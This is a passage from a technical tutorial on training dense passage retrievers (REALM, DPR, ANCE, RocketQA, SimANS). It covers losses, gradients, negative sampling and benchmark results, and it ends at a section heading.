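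Between rebuilds, the old vectors only affect which passages become candidates. The training job then encodes those candidates again with the current encoder and computes the probabilities and gradients from the new vectors. An out-of-date index can therefore cause the search to miss a good passage, but it doesn't distort the gradients for the passages it finds.

Pretraining ran for 200,000 steps of 512 sentences each on 64 of Google's TPU chips, with another 16 encoding the passages. Rebuilding the index every 500 steps meant encoding all of Wikipedia about 400 times, or some 5.2 billion passages. The reader processed only about 820 million pairs of a sentence and a candidate passage in the same period, but each pair took more work because the model also had to learn from it.

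The relative cost of rebuilding depends on the size of the reader. Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, estimate it as

$$\frac{N\times P_{\text{retriever}}}{4\times B\times K\times P_{\text{reader}}\times R}$$

where N is the number of passages, B the number of training examples per step, K the number of passages the reader receives for each example, and R the number of steps between rebuilds. The two P's are the models' parameter counts. The 4 is there because a training step takes about four times as much computation as simply running the model. With 37 million passages, 64 examples per step, 20 passages each, a rebuild every 1,000 steps and a reader 25 times the size of the retriever, rebuilding adds about 30% to the cost of training.

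Izacard and colleagues also describe a method that takes less computation. It fetches from the old index ten times as many passages as the reader needs, then reorders them with the current encoder. This adds about 10% more computation, but if the encoder has changed a lot, the best passages may not be among those fetched.

*Revela* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a retriever without an index. It puts 16 short pieces of text in a batch and trains a language model to predict each word in a piece from the words before it and the other 15 pieces. The retriever's similarity scores set how much each of the other pieces contributes, so better predictions require better scores. Training on Wikipedia took about 44 hours on four A100 GPUs. The trained retriever matched E5 on BEIR, a broad set of retrieval tests, with about a thousandth of the training data. E5 was pretrained on 270 million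 text pairs. However, Revela's batches follow the order of the articles, so its retriever mostly compares neighbouring pieces during training and, unlike REALM's, never has to choose from millions of passages.

When Guu and colleagues fine-tuned REALM on questions, they built the index once and kept the passage vectors fixed, as in ORQA, training only the question encoder and the reader. They thought further rebuilding might help, and *End-to-End Training of Neural Retrievers for Open-Domain Question Answering* supports this. In its experiment, training the passage encoder as well as the question encoder raised top-20 accuracy on Natural Questions from 83.2% to 84.0% and top-1 accuracy from 54.5% to 56.8%. This required rebuilding the index every 500 steps and used 240 GPUs.

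### What the pretraining added

On the Natural Questions test set, REALM reached an exact-match score of 39.2% after pretraining on Wikipedia sentences and 40.4% after pretraining on news, compared with 33.3% for ORQA. REALM and ORQA used the same fine-tuning data and settings, so the gain comes from the pretraining. T5, a Google language model that answered from its parameters alone, scored 34.5% with 11 billion parameters, over 30 times as many as REALM's 330 million. These results are from 2020.

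Guu and colleagues then changed one part at a time and measured the effect on the Natural Questions development set. They measured recall at 5, another name for top-5 accuracy, before fine-tuning the system on questions, and exact match after fine-tuning.

| Version | Exact match | Recall at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full REALM | 38.2% | 38.5% |
| REALM's retriever, reader from plain BERT | 37.4% | 38.5% |
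| ORQA's retriever, REALM's reader | 35.3% | 13.9% |
| ORQA | 31.3% | 13.9% |
| REALM with random word pieces hidden | 32.3% | 24.2% |
| REALM with random runs of words hidden | 35.3% | 26.1% |
| REALM with an index 30 times staler | 28.7% | 15.1% |

Most of the gain comes from the retriever. Giving ORQA the pretrained retriever raises exact match by 6.1 points, and giving it the pretrained reader raises it by 4.0. Using both raises it by only 6.9, so the two improvements largely overlap. Improving either component can apparently make up for some of the other's errors.

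The choice of hidden words matters about as much. When REALM hid random word pieces, it scored only one point higher than ORQA in exact match and used far more computation. Hiding random runs of words instead raised exact match by three points but recall by less than two, so that change may have helped the reader more than the retriever.

When the index was rebuilt only about once every 15,000 steps, recall stayed barely above the level ICT had reached, and exact match fell 2.6 points below ORQA's, so the system did worse than with no pretraining at all. One possible explanation is the cold-start problem. If the stale index kept returning passages that no longer suited the encoders, the reader may have learned to ignore them. Guu and colleagues did not test this, and they published no results for versions that leave out the empty passage, the exclusion of the source passage or ICT. The case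 for those three safeguards rests on the reasoning behind them and, for ICT, on the weak results of starting from BERT.

REALM's jump in recall from 13.9% to 38.5% is also partly due to a weak starting point. *End-to-End Training of Neural Retrievers for Open-Domain Question Answering* reports 32.3% for ICT alone and a further 9.4 points from hiding names. The collections and test questions differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a better ICT retriever leaves less room for improvement.

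The advantage of the extra pretraining nearly disappeared once the retriever was fine-tuned on all the labelled passages in Natural Questions. Top-20 accuracy was 82.1% with the extra pretraining and 81.8% with ICT alone. The extra pretraining was clearly better only when the retriever had less than about 40% of the labelled data, so it is most useful in fields with few labelled questions or passages.

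### How much better REALM could have been

REALM's design can do better than its published scores. *Simple and Efficient ways to Improve REALM* (Balachandran, Vaswani and colleagues, 2021) found that REALM was "significantly undertrained" during fine-tuning. Guu and colleagues had fine-tuned it on a single GPU with 12 gigabytes of memory, one question at a time, with five passages for the reader. Balachandran and colleagues first repeated this setup and got an exact match of 39.4% on the Natural Questions test set, one point below the published result. They then trained on 16 questions at a time, gave the reader ten passages and replaced the approximate search with an exact one. Exact match rose to 42.8%, and spreading the work over eight TPU cores cut the training time from two days to 12 hours.

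They made these three changes together, so we can't tell which one mattered most. Top-10 retrieval accuracy on the development set rose only from 68.8% to 69.5%, so most of the gain probably came from the reader, which had plenty of room to improve. In the original setup, the reader answered only about 36% of the development questions correctly, although the passages it read contained the answer string for about 63%.

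Balachandran and colleagues also examined REALM's retrieval errors. For a question about how whiptail lizards reproduce, it returned a passage on *MLB Whiparound*, a television programme about baseball, possibly because both names contain "whip". They attribute such errors partly to the fine-tuning, which still used ORQA's rule that any passage containing the answer string is correct. They therefore added a loss that rewards passages people had marked as evidence. A retrieved passage counted as marked if at least half its words overlapped with the evidence. This raised exact match to 43.2%. Giving the trained reader 100 passages per question, with no further training, raised it to 44.8%.

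Training without marked passages reached 42.8%, higher than the 41.5% that Karpukhin and colleagues reported for DPR in 2020. DPR's lead of about one point over the original REALM is therefore weak evidence that training on marked passages produces a better retriever than training by predicting missing words.

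## DPR: contrasting labelled passages with wrong ones

ORQA and REALM have to infer which passages are useful, whereas DPR learns this from human labels. In Natural Questions, annotators marked the Wikipedia passages in which they found the answers, and Karpukhin and colleagues trained the retriever to score these passages above wrong ones. They trained the reader separately. DPR starts directly from BERT, without ICT or REALM's pretraining on hidden names.

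DPR's labelled data is small compared with the roughly 410 million pairs used in ORQA's ICT training. Karpukhin and colleagues matched each marked passage to one of their own 100-word blocks and dropped the question if the match failed, which left 58,880 of the 79,168 training questions.

### The loss and its gradient

Each training question q comes with one right passage p⁺, called the positive, and n wrong passages, called negatives. The loss is the negative logarithm of the positive's softmax probability:

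$$L=-\log P^+,\qquad P^+=\frac{e^{s(q,p^+)}}{e^{s(q,p^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s(q,p_j^-)}}$$

This is a contrastive loss, also called InfoNCE, and it has the same form as the loss for ICT. To find its gradient, write the logarithm of the fraction as a difference, with s⁺ for the positive's score and s_j for the score of negative j:

$$L=-s^++\log\Big(e^{s^+}+\sum_{j}e^{s_j}\Big)$$

The derivatives are then

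$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s^+}=-(1-P^+),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=P_j$$

Training lowers the loss by pushing the positive passage's score up in proportion to 1 − P⁺ and each negative passage's score down in proportion to that passage's probability. As in REALM, these pushes add up to zero.

The label makes the most difference when the right passage ranks low. In the Alabama example, suppose the passage on congressional districts has a probability of 0.05 and the one on food tax has 0.20. ORQA's early loss would favour the food tax passage. If the districts passage is the labelled positive, DPR's loss pushes it up by 0.95 and the food tax passage down by 0.20.

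Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Deep Contrastive Learning Batch Size under Memory Limited Setup*, work out what this does to the vectors. If h_p is the vector of passage p, a training step moves the question's vector in the direction

$$h_{p^+}-\sum_{p}P_p\,h_p$$

where the sum covers the positive and all the negatives. The question moves towards its positive and away from the average of all the passages, weighted by probability. A negative with a probability close to zero has almost no effect on this average, so the retriever learns very little from it.

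### Three questions, nine scores

For each question, DPR uses the positives of the other questions in the batch as negatives, as ORQA did in ICT. These in-batch negatives avoid encoding separate negatives for every question, which would take a lot of computation.

A batch might contain three questions, each with its positive passage. The first question is about the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings*, and its positive is the passage on Sala Baker. The second is about the water between England and Ireland, and its positive is the passage on the Irish Sea. The third is about who plays Thoros of Myr, and its positive is a passage on a *Game of Thrones* episode that names the actor. The encoders produce three question vectors and three passage vectors, and the dot product of each question vector with each passage vector gives nine scores. The scores below are made up, with the softmax probabilities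 for each row in brackets.

| Question | Sala Baker | Irish Sea | *Game of Thrones* episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad guy | **4 (0.72)** | 0 (0.01) | 3 (0.27) |
| Body of water | 0 (0.02) | **4 (0.96)** | 0 (0.02) |
| Thoros of Myr | 4 (0.72) | 0 (0.01) | **3 (0.27)** |

The positives are on the diagonal, in bold, and every other cell is a negative. The losses for the three rows are 0.33, 0.04 and 1.33, and the batch's loss is their average. The second question has little effect on training because its loss is already close to zero. For the third, the retriever scores the passage about Sala Baker, an actor from the wrong fantasy series, higher than the correct passage. Training pushes the *Game of Thrones* passage's score up by 0.73 and the Sala Baker passage's score down by 0.72.

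The Sala Baker passage's column shows a push of +0.28 from its own question, −0.02 from the second and −0.72 from the third, which add up to −0.46. A single training step can therefore correct a passage that scores too highly for several questions.

In a batch of 128 questions, encoding 128 positives gives 16,384 scores and 127 negatives for each question. Without sharing passages between questions, the same number of negatives would require encoding 16,384 passages. However, a negative can happen to be a correct passage. If two questions in a batch were about Sauron, the positive for one might also answer the other, and training would still lower its score for that other question. This should be rare when the 128 questions are drawn at random from nearly 59,000.

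### Choosing the wrong passages

Karpukhin and colleagues trained DPR with several kinds of negatives and compared the results on the Natural Questions development set. "Gold" negatives are passages labelled as positives for other questions. In the first three rows, the questions in a batch do not share negatives.

| Negatives for each question | Top-5 accuracy | Top-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 random passages | 47.0% | 77.8% |
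| 7 from BM25 | 50.0% | 74.8% |
| 7 gold, from outside the batch | 42.6% | 78.3% |
| 7 gold, in-batch | 51.1% | 80.8% |
| 31 gold, in-batch | 52.1% | 82.1% |
| 127 gold, in-batch | 55.8% | 83.1% |
| 31 in-batch, plus 1 from BM25 | 65.0% | 84.4% |
| 31 in-batch, plus 2 from BM25 | 64.5% | 84.0% |
| 127 in-batch, plus 1 from BM25 | 65.8% | 84.9% |

Taking the seven gold negatives from inside the batch rather than outside it raises top-5 accuracy by 8.5 points, although the passages are of the same kind. Karpukhin and colleagues don't explain the gain. Part of it may come from training each in-batch passage against every question in the batch, since a passage from outside is scored against only one question in that step.

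The largest gain comes from BM25 negatives, which are passages that share many words with the question but do not contain the answer string. Adding one per question to 31 in-batch negatives raises top-5 accuracy by 12.9 points and top-100 accuracy by 2.3 points. Adding a second brings no further gain.

The gradient helps to explain why one passage can matter so much. Once the positive's probability reaches 0.98, 127 in-batch negatives share the remaining 0.02, so the gradient on each negative's score averages about 0.00016. If a BM25 passage is then added with a score only 1 below the positive's, it gets a probability of about 0.27. The loss rises again, and almost all of the gradient lowering the negatives' scores now applies to that passage.

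But BM25 negatives alone are not enough. Training with seven of them gave better top-5 accuracy than training with seven gold or random passages from outside the batch, but the worst top-100 accuracy in the table. A retriever trained with only close matches as negatives may get too little practice rejecting unrelated passages.

In *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too*, Lee, Wettig and Chen (2021) tested these two skills separately. For topic, they measured how well a retriever separated the right passage from random Wikipedia passages, and found in-batch negatives very effective. For detail, the negative was the right passage with the sentence containing the answer removed. On this test, DensePhrases, which stores vectors for phrases and uses other phrases from the same passage as negatives, did better than DPR trained with BM25 negatives. DensePhrases also ranked a passage containing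 the answer first for 51.1% of questions in Natural Questions, compared with 44.2% for DPR, though their top-20 accuracy was almost equal. The deleted-sentence test probably favours DensePhrases, but Lee, Wettig and Chen saw similar trends with other hard negatives.

*Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) reports that adding BM25 negatives to in-batch training also helps on MS MARCO, raising the mean reciprocal rank from 0.261 to 0.299. This measure is the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, with a score of 0 if no relevant passage is in the top ten.

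They warn that BM25 negatives can bias a retriever towards word matching. It isn't obvious that the bias runs in that direction, because training on these negatives lowers the scores of passages that share many words with the question. Their other objection seems stronger: BM25 misses wrong passages that are close in meaning but use different words. For example, DPR confused Thoros of Myr with Thor Heyerdahl, and BM25 is unlikely to have suggested a passage mentioning Heyerdahl as a negative. ANCE addresses this by taking negatives from the retriever's own search results.

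### How much the batch size matters

In Karpukhin and colleagues' table, increasing the number of in-batch negatives from 7 to 127 raises top-5 accuracy from 51.1% to 55.8%. But a larger batch also averages each update over more questions, which makes training steadier. An experiment by Gao and colleagues helps separate the two effects. They trained DPR in three ways, each with one BM25 negative per question, and measured top-20 accuracy on Natural Questions.

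Accuracy was 71.9% with batches of eight. Adding up the gradients from 16 such batches before each update raised it to 77.2%. Each update then covered 128 questions, but the loss still compared each question only with the passages in its own batch of eight. A true batch of 128 reached 79.3%. So of the 7.4-point gain, 5.3 points came from larger updates and 2.1 from the extra negatives. A batch of 512 reached 79.9%. These are single runs, and differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

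A full batch of 128 is hard to fit on a small GPU because every question's gradient depends on every passage in the batch. To reduce the memory needed, Gao and colleagues encoded the batch in small pieces and kept only the vectors. They computed the loss and its gradient for each vector, then encoded the pieces again to update the encoders. This method gives the same result as processing the full batch at once and takes about 20% longer. They used it to train DPR in 31 hours on one consumer GPU, while the original training took about a day on eight professional GPUs.

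Recent models still use DPR's loss, with different mixtures of negatives. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers*, give each question 15 hard negatives and share them across a batch of 32, so every question has 512 candidate passages. The model in *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) uses in-batch negatives in pretraining but not in fine-tuning, where each question has its own eight candidates. In-batch negatives are therefore still common, but they don't have to be the main source of negatives when good hard negatives are available.

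### Dot product without a temperature

An early version of the DPR paper reported that cosine brought no significant improvement over the dot product, and the final version ranks cosine below the dot product. Neither version gives scores for cosine. DPR's loss has no temperature, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1, and the appendix on similarity functions doesn't mention one.

If Karpukhin and colleagues tested cosine with this same loss, it had a severe handicap. With 128 questions and one BM25 negative each, a question has up to 255 wrong passages. In the best conceivable case, the positive has a cosine of 1 and every negative has a cosine of −1. The positive's probability is then

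$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+255\,e^{-1}}\approx 0.028$$

Even with a perfect ranking, the positive passage would therefore get a probability of less than 3%, and training would keep pushing its score up almost as hard as at the start. Dot products have no such limit, because the encoders can make the vectors longer. Later models such as BGE remove the problem by dividing cosines by a small temperature, so DPR's result is weak evidence against cosine in general.

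The released code is another reason for doubt. A GitHub user reported that its cosine function fails when a batch contains different numbers of questions and passages. The numbers always differ when each question has a BM25 negative. Karpukhin and colleagues may have used other code for their test.

Anyone using DPR's trained encoders should compare their vectors with the same similarity measure used in training. The documentation for Sentence Transformers, a widely used software library, tells users to use dot product rather than cosine similarity for DPR.

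The appendix also tests the triplet loss, which compares the positive with one negative at a time:

$$L_{\text{triplet}}=\max\left(0,\;1-s^++s^-\right)$$

The triplet loss pushes equally on every negative that scores within 1 of the positive or above it, and not at all on the rest. With dot products, the softmax loss did better than the triplet loss, with top-1 accuracy of 44.9% against 41.6% and top-20 accuracy of 78.1% against 77.2%. With straight-line distance, the triplet loss did better, also reaching 78.1% in top-20 accuracy. These differences are small compared with the effect of adding one BM25 negative.

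### When only the answer is known

TriviaQA, WebQuestions and CuratedTREC supply questions and answers but no usable labelled passages. For these datasets, Karpukhin and colleagues ran a BM25 search and used the highest-ranked passage containing the answer as the positive. If none of the top 100 passages contained the answer, they dropped the question. This removed 23% of the training questions in TriviaQA, 28% in WebQuestions and 17% in CuratedTREC.

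The method biases the training data toward word matching in two ways. It drops questions on which BM25 failed, which are the ones where a dense retriever could add most. For the remaining questions, it favours positives that repeat the question's words. If it had to find a positive for the "bad guy" question, it would probably select a passage containing both "bad guy" and "Sauron" over the one on Sala Baker, and DPR would lose an example that links "bad guy" to "villain".

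The damage may be modest, since DPR scored only about a point lower on Natural Questions when its positive passages came from a BM25 search. However, that search used the answer as well as the question.

### DPR against BM25

The table gives top-20 accuracy on the five test sets. Its second set of BM25 scores comes from *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, in which Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) ran DPR's released encoders and BM25 with their own search software.

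| Test set | BM25, original | BM25, rerun | DPR, trained on this set | DPR, trained on four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1% | 62.9% | 78.4% | 79.4% |
| TriviaQA | 66.9% | 76.4% | 79.4% | 78.8% |
| WebQuestions | 55.0% | 62.4% | 73.2% | 75.0% |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9% | 80.7% | 79.8% | 89.1% |
| SQuAD | 68.8% | 71.1% | 63.2% | 51.6% |

Ma and colleagues reproduced DPR's scores to within half a point, but their BM25 scores averaged almost seven points higher than those in the DPR paper. They could not find the cause because Karpukhin and colleagues had not released their BM25 code.

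DPR's lead on Natural Questions remains large, at 15.5 points instead of 19.3, but on TriviaQA it shrinks from 12.5 points to 3. The writers of TriviaQA's questions already knew the answers, which may favour word matching more than the original scores suggested. On CuratedTREC, the DPR trained on that set alone falls slightly behind BM25, but this result is unreliable because the set has only 1,125 usable training questions. When the same group retrained DPR from scratch in *Another Look at DPR* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2022), it scored 85.1% on CuratedTREC instead of 79.8%.

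CuratedTREC gains most from training on four sets together because it has the fewest questions of its own. Karpukhin and colleagues left SQuAD out of this mixture, so the 51.6% is DPR's score on SQuAD without training on it. BM25 beats DPR on SQuAD in every comparison, probably for the same reasons it beats ORQA there.

The weaker baseline also affected the DPR paper's results for combining the two methods. In that paper, adding BM25's scores to those of the DPR model trained on four datasets lowered top-20 accuracy on Natural Questions from 79.4% to 78.0%. In the replication, adding them raised accuracy from 79.5% to 82.6%. The two methods find very different passages. On Natural Questions, only about 6% of all the passages in either method's top 20 appear in both.

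### What a thousand examples can teach

Karpukhin and colleagues found that DPR needed only 1,000 labelled examples from Natural Questions to beat BM25 on the development set, and that its accuracy kept rising up to the full 59,000. They compared DPR with their own, weaker BM25, so it might have needed more examples to beat a stronger one.

A model can't learn what most words mean from a thousand questions, so nearly all of that knowledge must come from BERT. Yao, Wang and Zuccon (2025), in *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning*, examined how much DPR's training adds. They trained a linear classifier to pick the one relevant passage out of two to five, given the vectors of the question and the passages. The classifier generally did better with vectors from plain BERT than with vectors from DPR's two encoders.

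Plain BERT is nevertheless a terrible retriever, as the experiments on REALM's cold-start problem showed. The two results are compatible because the classifier can learn any linear combination of the numbers in the vectors, while a retriever has only the dot product. DPR's training seems mainly to rearrange what BERT already encodes so that the dot product reflects it, which could explain why so few examples are enough.

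This does not hold for every dense retriever. Yao and colleagues ran the same test on RepLLaMA, a retriever built from the much larger Llama model, and its later layers gave far better results than those of the original Llama.

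## ANCE: choosing hard negatives from the whole corpus

ANCE (Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Estimation) periodically searches the whole collection with the dense retriever it is training and uses the highest-ranked wrong passages as the next negatives. For the question about Thoros of Myr, these could include the biography that DPR returned by mistake.

*Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (Xiong, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) kept the form of DPR's loss but changed the negatives. ANCE takes them from the retriever's current top 200 passages, and in these experiments each question had one negative. ANCE also uses one encoder for both questions and passages, while DPR uses two.

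### Why easy negatives teach so little

With a single negative, the softmax probability that sets the push on its score simplifies to

$$P^-=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,s^+-s^-}}$$

Suppose the positive passage scores 10. A negative that scores 2 has a probability of 0.0003, and one that scores 9 has a probability of 0.27. The loss therefore pushes the second negative's score down about 800 times as strongly. *LLM2IR* describes an extreme case in which training without hard negatives brought the loss to zero after the first batch. The positives were random crops of the same document, so the model could probably recognise them by their overlapping text.

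Xiong and colleagues turn this into a general argument about sampling. Training on a few negatives gives a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole collection. The noise is smallest when the probability of picking a passage is proportional to the size of its gradient:

$$p^*(d^-)\propto\left\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\ell(d^+,d^-)\right\rVert$$

Here ℓ is the loss on one positive d⁺ and one negative d⁻, and θ is the encoder's parameters. Computing the gradient for millions of passages would take too long, so ANCE uses a high retrieval score as a sign of a large gradient.

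But this argument assumes that each sampled gradient is divided by the passage's sampling probability, so that the average still equals the gradient over the whole collection. ANCE's loss doesn't include this correction, so choosing hard negatives both reduces noise and gives the top-ranked passages more weight in the training objective.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Dense Retrieval Model Training with Hard Negatives*, start from this change of objective and count how many wrong passages outrank the right one. Training with random negatives minimises the total count over all questions, so one question whose right passage is at rank 1,000,001 weighs as much as 100,000 questions whose right passage is at rank 11. If the negatives come only from the top 200, that first question counts for at most 200 errors, as much as 20 of the others. This suits a search system much better,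 since its users never see rank 1,000,001. Zhan and colleagues also reject the convergence argument for ANCE, which they find at odds with experimental results. Their own analysis is also a simplification, because it counts all errors equally, whereas the softmax loss weights them.

### How rarely random batches help

Most passages in a large collection have nothing to do with a given question. Suppose 100 of Wikipedia's 21 million passages are hard negatives for it. Each randomly drawn passage then has a probability of 100/21,000,000 of being one of them, and 128 draws give an expected number of

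$$\frac{128\times100}{21{,}000{,}000}\approx0.0006$$

Only about one question in 1,600 would get a hard negative from its batch. A batch would need 210,000 random passages to contain an average of one hard negative per question. Xiong and colleagues print the formula for this expectation with the collection size squared in the denominator, which would make the figure about three in 100 billion. The correct formula divides by the collection size itself, and the result is still small enough to support their point.

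The ANCE paper also reports how often the training negatives were among the 100 wrong passages that the trained retriever scored highest. The overlap was 0% for random in-batch negatives, even when the hardest passage in each batch was chosen. It was 15% for BM25 negatives, in line with how little BM25's results overlap with DPR's. For ANCE it started at 63% and rose to 100%, as expected when the retriever itself selects the negatives. The gradients on ANCE's negatives were orders of magnitude larger than those on in-batch negatives.

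### The training loop

The retriever's mistakes are useful as negatives only once it is reasonably good, so Xiong and colleagues first trained ANCE's encoder on MS MARCO with BM25 negatives. They then ran a training job and an encoding job in parallel, as in REALM.

For each training question, ANCE retrieves the top 200 passages from the latest index, removes the labelled positives, and picks one of the rest at random as the negative. The training job uses these negatives for 10,000 batches while the encoding job prepares the next index. Both jobs had the same number of GPUs. Encoding takes up nearly all of the rebuild time, because encoding the full collection takes ten hours on one GPU and building the index takes ten seconds.

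As in REALM, an old index affects only which passages are chosen. But if the retriever changes too much between rebuilds, the wrong passages it used to rank highly may no longer rank highly. Zhan and colleagues show that if training never refreshes its hard negatives, it keeps pushing those same passages down the ranking, and the loss can reach zero while other wrong passages, which never enter the loss, rank above the right one.

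Rebuilding the index every 5,000 batches made training smoother but took twice as many GPUs for encoding. Doubling the learning rate lowered the score on MS MARCO from 0.33 to 0.29. Drawing negatives from the top 500 instead of the top 200 lowered it from 0.33 to 0.31.

### What the harder negatives added

These scores are mean reciprocal ranks over the top ten results (MRR@10), which are higher when the first relevant passage is nearer the top. The table gives the results for the MS MARCO development set from 2020.

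| Negatives used in training | MRR@10 |
|---|---|
| Random, in-batch | 0.261 |
| Hardest passage in the batch | 0.256 |
| BM25 | 0.299 |
| BM25 plus random | 0.311 |
| BM25 first, then BM25 plus random | 0.306 |
| BM25 first, then ANCE | 0.330 |

The model in the second-to-last row has the same warm-up as ANCE but then continues with ordinary negatives. It scores no better than a model trained on BM25 and random negatives from the start, so the warm-up does not explain ANCE's gain. That gain, 0.019 over the best alternative, is smaller than the loss from doubling the learning rate, and Xiong and colleagues tried only a handful of settings.

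On Natural Questions, ANCE reached a top-20 accuracy of 81.9%, compared with 78.4% for DPR. On TriviaQA the difference was only 0.9 points. The ANCE models started from DPR's released weights, so the comparison measures the gain from training a finished DPR further on harder negatives. Some of that gain may come from the extra training itself, because Xiong and colleagues did not train DPR for the same extra time on its old negatives. The better retrieval also improved answers, raising exact match on Natural Questions from 44.1% to 46.0% with the reader from Lewis and colleagues' system.

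*RocketQA* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2020), from Baidu, weakens the case that random negatives are the bottleneck. It shared passages across eight GPUs, which gave each MS MARCO question 4,095 random negatives. Starting from BERT and without any mined negatives, it reached an MRR@10 of 0.327, almost the same as ANCE. By the formula above, with 8.8 million passages and 100 hard ones, each question should have had an average of only 0.05 hard negatives per batch. Passages just outside the top 100 are evidently still useful for training, and a huge batch contains more of them. The two models started from different pretrained language models and trained for different lengths of time, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that a larger batch can replace some of the mining.

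### Forgetting after each refresh

Changing the negatives can also make ANCE worse on questions it has already trained on. In *Reduce Catastrophic Forgetting of Dense Retrieval Training with Teleportation Negatives*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2022) found that after a single refresh, ANCE's rankings got worse for 20% to 30% of its training questions.

For the question "most popular breed of rabbit", the search for negatives alternated between two groups of wrong documents. Training on the first group pushed the question's vector away from it and towards the second, so the next search returned the second group. Training on the second group brought the first back. The reciprocal rank of the right passage went from 0.14 to 0.08, then to 0.13, 0.11 and 0.13. For many questions like this one, each group reflected a different common error, such as retrieving documents that cover only part of the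 question.

Sun and colleagues train on some negatives from earlier rounds alongside the new ones. They also add the passages closest to the positive, which are likely to become hard negatives soon because training pulls the question towards the positive. With both changes, MRR@10 on MS MARCO reached 0.391, compared with 0.382 for the same pretrained model with ordinary mining, and BM25 negatives were no longer necessary.

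ADORE, a method by Zhan and colleagues, instead trains only the question encoder, as ORQA does, so every training step can search an up-to-date index for the current hardest negatives. *SimANS* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2022) lists an MRR@10 of 0.405 for ADORE and 0.377 for ANCE on MS MARCO's document collection.

### When the wrong passage is right

Most MS MARCO questions have only one labelled positive, so a passage at the top of the ranking may have no label because nobody checked it. For one question, "How many kilohertz in a megahertz", the passage that RocketQA's first retriever ranked second is unlabelled, but it explains that kilo means a thousand and mega a million, and that 0.005 megahertz equals 5 kilohertz. ANCE's rule would make this passage a candidate negative.

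Such a false negative does harm because training pushes down the highest-scoring negatives hardest, even when the retriever was right to score them highly. If the labelled passage scores 10 and the unlabelled one 11, the unlabelled one has a probability of 0.73, and training pushes it down almost three times as hard as it would a true negative that scores 9. Because the labelled and unlabelled passages have similar vectors, the same step may also push the question away from its labelled positive.

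Qu and colleagues checked the top unlabelled passages for 100 MS MARCO questions by hand and found that about 70% were relevant. They then trained with and without filtering out such passages.

| RocketQA training | MS MARCO, MRR@10 | Natural Questions, top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random negatives only | 0.333 | 68.9% |
| With unfiltered hard negatives | 0.260 | 68.0% |
| With filtered hard negatives | 0.364 | 73.2% |
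| With filtered negatives and extra questions | 0.370 | 74.0% |

In RocketQA's experiments on MS MARCO, training with unfiltered mined negatives was much worse than training without mined negatives. This seems to conflict with ANCE, which improved without a filter. One likely reason is that ANCE draws evenly from the top 200 passages, so only 5% of its picks come from the top ten, where relevant passages are most common. ANCE also uses one mined negative per question, while RocketQA used four. Neither paper tests these explanations.

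RocketQA's filter is a cross-encoder. Qu and colleagues first trained a dual encoder with random negatives, then trained the cross-encoder on passages the dual encoder retrieved. They kept a mined passage as a negative only if the cross-encoder scored its relevance below 0.1. The cross-encoder also labelled passages for 1.7 million new questions, with scores above 0.9 counting as positive. These additional labels produced the last row of the table. In a manual check, more than 90% of the cross-encoder's labels were correct.

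The cross-encoder learned from the same incomplete labels. On MS MARCO, its negatives were drawn at random from the top 1,000 results, which should have kept the share of false negatives fairly low, but some of its errors probably come from gaps in the labels.

### Choosing negatives by their distance from the positive

SimANS avoids the cross-encoder and uses only the retriever's scores. Zhou and colleagues measured the gradients for the top 200 negatives on MS MARCO. The average gradient fell slowly with rank, to about a quarter of its highest value. The variance was much larger for the top ten than for the rest, which they attribute to false negatives. The positives' average rank was close to the point where the variance dropped. SimANS therefore prefers negatives that score about as high as the positive:

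$$p_i\propto\exp\left(-a\left(s(q,d_i)-s(q,d^+)-b\right)^2\right)$$

The constant a sets how sharply the probability falls with distance, and b moves its peak above or below the positive's score. On Natural Questions, a = 0.5 and b = 0 worked best. With these values and a positive that scores 10, a passage scoring 9 or 11 is 0.61 times as likely to become a negative as one scoring 10. A passage scoring 7 or 13 is only 0.01 times as likely, whereas ANCE would give all five passages the same chance.

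Replacing ANCE's sampling with this method raised top-5 accuracy on Natural Questions from 71.8% to 74.3%. Using it in RocketQA raised accuracy from 74.0% to 76.7%. RocketQA's cross-encoder had already filtered out false negatives, so this second gain suggests that the method does more than remove them.

Many current systems instead discard every mined passage that scores at least 95% as high as the positive. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes models that search images of document pages, takes this rule from an earlier system, NV-Retriever. If the positive has a cosine of 0.80, the rule discards every passage that scores 0.76 or higher, including the passages at 0.80 that SimANS would pick most often.

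Each rule suits a different case, and a score alone isn't enough to tell which case applies. If the labelled passage ranks first and two others score almost the same, those two may well be relevant too, and the 95% rule is safer. If the labelled passage ranks fortieth because the retriever encoded the question poorly, most passages ranked near it are probably wrong and make good negatives.

The same problem affects in-batch negatives, and *Compass-Embedding v4* (2026) points out that larger batches make false ones more likely. It leaves out any passage that belongs to the same class as the question. *MedHEB* (2026), a study of medical embeddings, instead leaves a passage out of the loss if it scores above the positive by more than a set margin δ. Its masked loss, with φ for the similarity of question i and passage j, is

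$$L=-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\phi(q_i,p_i^+)}{\phi(q_i,p_i^+)+\sum_j m_{ij}\,\phi(q_i,p_j^+)}$$

where B is the batch size and m_ij is 0 for the passages left out, as well as for the positive itself, and 1 for the others. This takes almost no extra computation, but it trusts the retriever's own scores. In the DPR example, the passage on Sala Baker scored 4 for the Thoros of Myr question and the right passage scored 3. With a small margin, the mask would remove the most useful negative in that batch.

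### Asking a language model to check the labels

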